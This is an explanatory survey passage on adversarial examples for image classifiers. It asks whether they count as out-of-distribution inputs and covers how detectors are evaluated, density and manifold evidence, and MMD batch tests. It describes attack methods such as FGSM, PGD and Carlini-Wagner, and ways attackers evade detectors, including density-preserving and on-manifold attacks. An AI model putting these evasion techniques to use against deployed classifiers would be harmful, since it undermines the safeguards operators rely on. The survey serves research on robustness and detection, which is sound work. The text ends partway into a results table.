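# Adversarial examples as out-of-distribution inputs, and detectors meant to catch both

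## Adversarial examples, unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels the altered copy, even though a person sees no difference between them. Classifiers also fail on unaltered inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and build novelty detectors to flag them. An altered photograph is arguably an unfamiliar kind of input too, so several groups have looked for a joint detector that catches both.

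### How a classifier reaches an answer

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU operation). The numbers that an inner layer computes are called its features, and in work on detection the word usually refers to the last layer before the output. The network uses the features to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses Z(x) for the logits of an input x, F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the probabilities, and C(x)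 for the label, which is the class with the largest probability. That probability is the network's confidence.

Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, or a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds larger photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take each photograph as an input of 150,528 numbers.

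Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, with no option for "none of these", and its output depends only on the gaps between logits. In a ten-class network, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 yields a confidence of 94%, whatever the image shows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks systematically give high confidence to inputs far from the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along a line leading far enough away from the data, the logits eventually change at constant rates, and the gap between the largest logit and the rest almost always keeps widening.

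Pixel values are bounded, so for images the evidence has to come from experiment. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images spread out. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images spread out in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. This means that an image the network confidently classifies as a cat is within reach of practically any starting point. It does not mean that the network classifies most noise as a cat, because every search began from fresh noise, which itself spreads in all directions.

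### Small changes, chosen to mislead

The term "adversarial examples" for such images goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a label they chose. With imperceptible changes, they got AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes more than ten times weaker brought accuracy to zero. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks trained on entirely different images. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker practise on a copy of the network.

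*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker increases each value by ε where the weight is positive and decreases it by ε where the weight is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them locally for the same arithmetic to apply.

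The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, z is an adversarial example if the classifier gives z a different label, z is a valid image and the distance between x and z is at most ε. The two most common distances are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. Digital images normally divide each value's range into 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it allows trade-offs between pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2 steps in all 3,072 values, or about 127 steps in just one. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, uses both of these budgets for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget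 of 4/255 for ImageNet. All of these budgets are easily computed stand-ins for "looks the same to a person".

Four methods of finding adversarial examples come up repeatedly:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It works out for each pixel value which direction increases the classifier's error and moves the value by the full ε that way.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out.
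- The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes no budget beforehand. It looks for the closest image x′ with a chosen wrong label by minimising ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ shrinks as the wrong class overtakes the others and c balances the two aims.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four different attacks in a row with no settings to tune.

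A test that uses a weak attack can overstate a classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the classifier was less robust than its own paper had reported.

### Inputs from outside the training data

A CIFAR-10 classifier given a photograph of a house number will label it "truck", "bird" or one of the eight other classes, because those are its only possible outputs. Nobody has attacked the classifier, but the photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning that it doesn't come from the distribution that produced the training data. Researchers often run this test with house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

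A novelty detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The response to a flagged input depends on the application; a driver-assistance system, for example, might hand control back to the driver. The simplest detectors treat low confidence from the classifier as a sign of unfamiliarity. They fail when the classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input, such as a house number shown to a network that wasn't trained on house numbers. Other detectors compare an input's features with those of the training images.

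In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) distinguish shifts in meaning, where an input belongs to a class absent from the network's training data, from shifts in appearance, where the class is familiar but the image has changed. They count adversarial examples as shifts in appearance and place them closest to ordinary data. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples should be called "out-of-distribution" at all.

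### From classifying attacked images to detecting them

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples is a classifier that labels them correctly. Researchers measure this with robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice researchers run a strong attack and count the images the classifier still gets right, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. Standard training produces almost no robustness. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean inputs (those with no attack applied) and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

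Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted. Mądry and colleagues framed it as two nested optimisations. The inner one searches for the most harmful perturbation of each training image, and the outer one adjusts the network's weights to reduce that harm. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attack in 2017, and robustness has improved slowly since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images, 93.6% against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

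In 2017, Carlini and Wagner knew of no defence that classified adversarial examples correctly, and they gave this as the reason recent work had turned to detecting and rejecting them instead. Detection was appealing because a detector only has to flag a manipulated image, without recovering its correct label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that detection is not much easier than classification if computing time is ignored, though researchers had largely considered it the easier task.

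### What the attacker knows

A claim that a detector "works" means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three situations.

In a fixed attack, the attacker targets only the classifier and doesn't know there is a detector. This test is the easiest to run, because ready-made attack software is enough, and the easiest for a detector to pass.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal weights, and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. The attacker usually adds a second penalty to the search, which is large when the detector would flag the image and zero when it would not. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of penalty often made a detector look much stronger than it was, because the search got stuck for numerical reasons. Some detectors also include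 a step, such as JPEG compression, that prevents the attacker from computing gradients (the directions in which to change the pixels), so the attacker has to replace that step with a smooth approximation. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because it was poorly designed, even when the detector is weak.

The third attacker has limited knowledge, knowing what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but having neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker relies on transferability, training a substitute on similar data and attacking it, hoping that the resulting images will also fool the defender's detector.

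The three tests are progressively harder to pass. A detector that misses fixed attacks will miss the others too, and one that withstands a competent adaptive attack should also withstand an attacker who knows less. The adaptive test therefore matters most for security, but it is still not universal practice. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) repeats the warning that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

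### True positives, false positives and AUROC

A detector can err by missing a bad input or by flagging a clean one. The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates.

Papers differ on which class they call "positive", which can confuse readers who compare them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary inputs as positive, so its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) uses the same phrase for the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar ones. In this report, "positive"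 always means an input the detector is supposed to flag.

Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it can hide poor performance at the threshold an operator would use. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 90%. The first ranks 90% of bad inputs as more suspicious than every clean one and the other 10% as less suspicious, so it can catch 90% of bad inputs with no false alarms. The second ranks 10% of clean inputs as more suspicious than every bad one and the rest as less suspicious, so it catches nothing if the operator tolerates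 false alarms on only 1% of clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) also recommends reporting a result at a fixed threshold, and advises against tuning that threshold on the unfamiliar data used for the final test, since researchers would not have that data in real use.

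AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare bad inputs are. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* lists this as an advantage, and it is one for comparing methods, but it is a serious gap when predicting how a detector will behave in use. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate has an AUROC of 99% if the scores of clean and attacked inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. On a test set that is half clean and half attacked, 95% of its alarms are correct. In a stream of 100,000 inputs where 1 in 1,000 is an attack, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so just under 2% of its alarms are correct.

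The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an illustration, and the true rate depends on who is attacking and how often. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the detector would have to keep its 95% true positive rate while wrongly flagging no more than about 1 in 1,000 clean inputs for at least half of its alarms to be real.

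## Whether an adversarial image is out of distribution

A novelty detector can catch adversarial examples only if they are unfamiliar in some way that the detector measures. Part of the disagreement about this comes from the four different meanings of "out of distribution" in the debate:

- The image has low probability density. Density measures how thickly the training distribution covers the area around a point.
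- The image lies off the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy.
- Attacked images as a group follow a different distribution from clean ones, whether or not any single image stands out.
- The classifier gets the image wrong.

Low density and distance from the manifold are different properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose data points spread along a line with a standard deviation of 1 and to either side of it with a standard deviation of 0.1. A point at the middle of the line but 0.2 to one side is two standard deviations off the line, yet its density is about 12 times that of a point on the line 3 units from the middle. If the data had no thickness, every point off the line would have zero density, but real photographs contain sensor noise, which gives the data some thickness.

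Neither property determines whether a group of images is out of distribution, either. A batch of 500 ordinary cat photographs follows a different distribution from CIFAR-10 as a whole, although each photograph is typical and lies on the manifold. Clean data always include a few rare or noisy images, so one odd image is no sign that its batch comes from a different distribution.

Adversarial images as a group must have a different distribution from clean images if they fool the classifier more often. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, and an attacker produces images that all fool it. All of the attacker's images fall in the region where the classifier is wrong, but only 5% of clean images do, so the two groups can't have the same distribution. This assumes that each image has one correct label and that the attack doesn't change it. To use this difference, a defender would have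 to know where the classifier is wrong.

### A small shift in 3,072 dimensions

A calculation with bell curves shows how a group can differ clearly as a whole while its individual members look normal. It is only an illustration, because images don't follow a bell curve.

Let each clean point x be a list of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker adds a vector v of length 1. The density of a point depends only on its squared norm ‖x‖², the sum of its squared coordinates, and a larger norm means a lower density. For clean points, the squared norm averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. The shift changes it to

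‖x + v‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x·v) + 1,

where x·v is the position of x along the direction v. That position has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the squared norm rises by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Compared with the natural spread of 78, this is almost invisible. A detector that scores single points by density would have an AUROC of about 50.4%, barely better than guessing. Even a detector that knew v and measured each point's position along it would reach only 76%.

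If every point has the same shift, the shift is easier to detect in a batch than in a single point. The average position of 16 points along v has a standard error of 1/4, so the shift puts it 4 standard errors from zero. A defender who doesn't know the direction has to test all 3,072 dimensions at once, which takes a couple of hundred points. If the clean average is known exactly, a test on 200 points with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift about 80% of the time.

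Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image. If each point moves by 1 in its own random direction, the shifts cancel out in the average. The only remaining change is an average rise of 1 in the squared norm, which takes about 38,000 points to detect 80% of the time.

The example is pessimistic in one respect. Its clean points vary equally in every direction, whereas photographs hardly vary in some directions because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. If the clean points had a standard deviation of only 0.01 along v, a single shifted point would be 100 standard deviations from the mean. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks move real images in such directions.

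### Density measurements on CIFAR-10

In *PixelDefend* (2017), Song, Nowozin and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that adversarial examples have low density. They trained a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, on clean CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives a density for the whole image. They then altered test images in five ways, within a budget of 8/255. Four were attacks on a classifier with 92% accuracy, and the fifth added random noise.

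To judge a single image, they ranked its density among those of the N training images:

p = (number of training images with equal or lower density + 1) / (N + 1).

If a new image comes from the training distribution, every value of p is about equally likely. Clean test images came close to this pattern, while all five kinds of altered image had too many low values. The effect was weaker for the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which both look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because of a shift in the input distribution, and compared this to training on MNIST digits and testing on photographs of house numbers. Earlier tests had also found a difference, but they needed many suspicious images at once.

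Their own results with random noise count against this explanation, because they show that low density isn't enough to cause errors. Only 175 of 10,000 clean test images fell below their density threshold, but 9,874 did once random noise was added. Yet the classifier labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones.

Song and colleagues replied that neural networks tend to tolerate noise, but the training data don't guarantee that they will. They described a classifier that gives a random label to any image below the density threshold. They estimated that it would correctly classify 90.6% of clean images but only 11.0% of noisy ones. This shows that good performance on clean images doesn't guarantee good performance in low-density regions, but it doesn't explain why real networks tolerate random noise there and fail on deliberate changes of the same maximum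 size.

Song and colleagues found that PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's density but is much less sensitive to changes that raise it, which limits its use as a detector. Their attacks ignored density, so they were not designed to make changes that raise it. Using a different density estimate, Carlini and Wagner found that attacked CIFAR-10 images often score as more typical than the originals.

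PixelDefend built on the density result by changing each incoming image to a more probable one nearby before classifying it, a procedure called purification. With an ordinary classifier, Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against their strongest attack at a budget of 8/255. They argued that an attack on the whole system would be hard to find, partly because a change that raises density has little to do with one that causes an error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported an attack that reduced accuracy to 9% at essentially the same budget, so moving an image towards higher density doesn't reliably remove the error.

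### Whether attacks leave the data manifold

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. Salvatore and colleagues found that, as with CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs of one class vary in only about 20 independent ways, although each photograph has 150,528 pixel values. Almost any direction in which an attacker changes an image therefore leads off the manifold on which these photographs lie.

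An attacker also needs to change an image only slightly, because the region that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class is so broad that it passes close to any image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The squared distance to it from a random point is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Across 18 real networks, higher robust accuracy went with regions of fewer dimensions, though even in the most robust networks the regions had about 250. This is a correlation, since nobody had trained the networks to have smaller regions.

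In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether attacks leave the manifold by building a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each letter shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For any altered image, they could search for the nearest image that the same process could have produced. For 4,377 adversarial examples, that nearest image was almost always the original, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same pattern for 3,837 adversarial examples made from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

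This is to be expected, because a well-trained classifier makes few errors anywhere on the manifold. Moving along it therefore barely changes the error, and the error grows fastest in a direction that points away from the manifold. But the experimental conditions also favoured this result. The perturbation budget was large, allowing each pixel value to change by about 77 of 255 steps, and almost any change to a character's plain background moves the image off the manifold.

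Stutz and colleagues point out that a defender can't use this measurement as a detector, because it requires the original image as well as the altered one. Without the original, the small distance the attack moved the image is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between images.

More recent work mostly supports the finding for standard attacks. *GeoDetect* (2026) examines vision-language models, which convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. In tests on the model CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images varied more in directions where those of clean images vary little. This result is about embeddings, so it doesn't establish that the pixels themselves are unusual. *NAPPure* (2025) says the typical purification defence is still based on the idea that attacked images are off the manifold.

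### Errors on the manifold

An image can fool a classifier without leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model for each class, which encodes an image as a short list of numbers and decodes the list back into an image. Their second attack changed these numbers, rather than the pixels, and decoded the result. The resulting images had meaningful changes, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail, and still fooled the classifier. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Some weren't strictly on the true manifold, since a trained generator only approximates it, but the attack also worked on the font dataset, where the manifold was known exactly.

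Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer errors on clean test images and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They concluded that an adversarial example on the manifold is a test error found by deliberate search.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied such errors on a manifold that is known exactly, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also titled *Adversarial Spheres*). The data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then ran a gradient attack that returned the point to its own sphere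 after every step. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

These errors lie exactly on the manifold, and their density is no lower than that of any other point on the same sphere. A detector that looks for off-manifold or low-density inputs would miss all of them.

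Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a small, fixed error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. For accuracy p in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the curve below it. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.1. The distance is small because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever pole one picks. Even if all the errors lie in one cap around a pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most points are.

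Gilmer and colleagues argue that nothing distinguishes adversarial examples from other errors in this setting, because most errors are close to a correctly classified point. A detector would therefore be unable to find any sign of tampering.

They are more cautious about real images. A typical network they trained on MNIST had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance to its nearest error was 1.3. They also constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images but has an average distance of 6.59. The geometry of MNIST therefore doesn't require errors to be as close as the network's were, and the conclusion from the spheres may not apply to real images. The sphere experiment refutes the general claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but it can't show how common the exceptions are among photographs.

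### Learning from images with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an adversarial perturbation adds only meaningless noise that happens to confuse one network. If it did, a second network could learn nothing from it.

Their "features" are any measurable patterns in the input, not just the numbers in a network's last layer. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a pattern f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where y is the correct label of image x. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful change to each image that the budget allows. A useful pattern that isn't robust is called a non-robust feature. It helps predict the label of clean images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to notice.

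The experiment had three steps:

1. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class.
2. They relabelled the image with the target class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", and to a person the new training set looked wrongly labelled throughout.
3. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

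One version of the experiment used random target classes, and the other used a fixed rule that always mapped each class to the same other class. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would learn to call every dog a cat and fail on the clean images.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced set of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
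| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the target class in clean images. This also explains transferability, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

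The result weakens the idea that a classifier fails on adversarial examples because they contain something absent from its training data, since the pattern that misleads it also appears there. The image as a whole may still be unusual. An image with the shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a cat may be very rare in clean data, even though each part is common. A detector could in principle look for that mismatch, but it would need to reliably recognise the shape, which the classifier has just failed to do.

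Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of adversarial example exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule. They then made perturbations that fooled one network but, by design, not four others trained in the same way from different starting points. Training on images with these perturbations gave 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Such perturbations exploit quirks of a single network and contain almost nothing that another network can learn.

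The two kinds also respond differently to further changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while those built around one network's quirks went back to the original label 86% of the time. A detector that flagged images whose labels changed under such alterations would catch most of the second kind and almost none of the first.

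An ordinary attack can produce either kind, depending on its budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each successful attack changed the combined output of the four other networks. They compared that change with the difference in output between two clean images from the classes involved. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks changed the output by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Results from one budget may therefore be a poor guide to the images an attacker makes with another.

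### How researchers classify adversarial examples

Many researchers count adversarial examples as a type of distribution shift. Karunanayake and colleagues, whose survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, group them with changes of style and domain as shifts in appearance. They distinguish adversarial perturbations from other changes in appearance by the attacker's malicious intent. An adversarially perturbed image from a new class has shifted in both appearance and meaning.

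The reasons given for treating the two problems together are practical. A single defence would be simpler to build and maintain than two, and adversarial and unfamiliar inputs may share patterns that a joint detector could use. Experiments have to test whether they do, since classifying both as out of distribution doesn't imply that they share a detectable signal. A detector also can't use the attacker's intent, because it isn't visible in the pixels.

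*Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) more formally defines a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for any given input the same. Adversarial examples fit this definition well, because an altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. But the definition sets no minimum size for the change, so the shift in the bell-curve example would qualify even though no detector could reliably find it from a single point. Calling adversarial examples a distribution shift is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't imply that a novelty detector will flag them.

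Others hold that the measured differences are specific to particular attacks. Evidence from Gilmer, Stutz and Crawford and their colleagues supports this view, showing that errors occur both on and off the data manifold and that the properties of attacked images change with the attack method and the perturbation budget. On this view, a detector that separates clean images from the output of one attack has learned to recognise that attack. The density results in PixelDefend are compatible with this view, as they covered several attacks but none designed to keep density high.

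A third approach judges an input by whether the model is likely to get it wrong. Sayyed and colleagues define out-of-distribution data in the usual way, by where the data come from, but they describe the purpose of rejection as finding inputs on which a prediction is probably incorrect. If that were the definition, every successful adversarial example would count as out of distribution. So would ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong, but most of the noisy images in Song and colleagues' experiment would not, because the classifier labelled them correctly.

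This definition matches what an operator cares about, since a strange image that gets the right label does no harm. But it gives the detector nothing to measure, because recognising an error requires information about the correct answer. With only two classes, a perfect error detector would yield a perfect classifier, as one could switch to the other label whenever the detector raised an alarm.

### The attacker chooses the distribution

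A new camera or a new kind of object produces unfamiliar images regardless of how the detector works, but an attacker can examine what the detector measures and design images to evade it. Any description of "the distribution of adversarial examples" must therefore specify the attack, the budget and what the attacker was trying to evade.

In the bell-curve example, an attacker can easily avoid a density check. The squared norm changes by 2(x·v) + 1, so choosing v with x·v = −1/2 leaves both the norm and the density unchanged. This condition removes only one of the 3,072 dimensions in which the attacker can move.

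Researchers have built attacks on the same principle for real data:

- *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) treats leaving the manifold as a weakness of ordinary attacks, because perturbations that do so tend to depend on one network and transfer badly to others. The proposed attack suppresses the part of the perturbation that leads off the manifold and keeps to the same budget. Some versions use nothing more elaborate than resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels.
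- *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) applies the idea to tables of data. Like the second attack of Stutz and colleagues, it changes an encoded version of the input and decodes the result.
- *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step, and steers the steps towards images that a classifier gets wrong. These images needn't lie within a small budget of any photograph, so they fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example. They can still fool a deployed classifier.

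Such attacks rely on a generator or a simple image operation to keep images natural, and the results may not lie on the true manifold. A defender with a better model of natural images might still detect them. Avoiding the detector also limits the changes an attacker can use to fool the classifier, and Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples much harder to obtain along the manifold than off it. A detector can therefore make attacks harder even if it can't rule them out. How much harder depends on how many changes fool the classifier without triggering the detector, and a test with a fixed attack can't measure that.

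## Statistical tests on batches of images

A change too small to find in one image may still be detectable in a batch, as the bell-curve example showed. Several groups have therefore looked for attacks with two-sample tests, which check whether two sets of data came from the same distribution. The defender collects incoming images into a batch and compares it with a reference set of clean images. These tests use the group sense of "out of distribution".

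The false alarm rate of a batch test is the probability that it flags a clean batch, and its power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually fix the false alarm rate at 5% and report the power. A power of 1.00 means that the test flagged every attacked batch, while a power of 0.05 means that it flagged attacked batches no more often than clean ones.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

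Most of these tests measure the difference between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The kernel's bandwidth determines how fast it falls.

Let x and x′ be independent draws from the clean distribution, and y and y′ independent draws from the distribution of the incoming images. With E standing for the average over such draws,

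MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

If the two distributions are the same, points are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, this is the only case in which the MMD is zero, so with unlimited data it would reveal any difference between the distributions. The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest gap between a function's means over the two distributions, among all functions in a certain smooth family.

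A defender has only samples, so they estimate each term by averaging the similarity over pairs of different points. For example, the reference set might be X = {0, 1} and the incoming set Y = {2, 3}, with similarity measured by the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). The two points within each set are 1 apart, which gives a similarity of 0.607. The four pairs across the sets are 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart, and their similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135 average 0.222. The estimated squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

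A permutation test determines whether an MMD of 0.77 is large. It pools all the points, reassigns them to two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD for each assignment. If both sets came from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "incoming" are arbitrary, and the original value is no more likely to be the largest than any other. The p-value is the share of all assignments, including the original one, whose MMD is at least as large as the original value. The test flags the batch if the p-value is at most 5%.

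| Groups | Similarity within first | Similarity within second | Twice the average similarity across | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.444 | 0.77 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.915 | −0.64 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.742 | −0.12 |

Some estimates are negative, although the true squared distance can't be, because the estimate is correct only on average. The original grouping has the largest value, but the test doesn't flag it because there are too few points. Four points can be split into a reference group and an incoming group in only six ways, and swapping the groups leaves the MMD unchanged, so two of the six assignments reach 0.77 and the p-value is 1/3. The lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, with three points in each group and 2/70, or about 0.03, with four. The test therefore needs at least four points per group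 to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however different the groups are.

With larger batches, there are too many assignments to try all of them, so the defender tries R random ones. If b of them give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). Flagging a batch when its p-value is at most 0.05 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any kernel and any batch size, though a badly chosen kernel lowers the test's power. This guarantee requires clean incoming images to be independent of one another and to come from the same distribution as the reference set.

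### The 2017 test and its failure

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs of several classifiers. They used MNIST, DREBIN and MicroRNA. DREBIN contains 129,013 Android apps, about 4% of them malicious. MicroRNA contains measurements from 3,966 blood serum samples, about a third of them from breast cancer patients.

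The adversarial examples came from FGSM and three other attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes only a few input values, choosing at each step the one that most affects the label. The other two target simpler classifiers. One pushes inputs across the boundary of a linear classifier, and the other changes the few values that send an input down a different branch of a decision tree.

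The goal for each attack was to find a batch size at which the test flagged all 200 random batches made up entirely of adversarial examples. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time, as they should.

| Attack | MNIST | DREBIN | MicroRNA |
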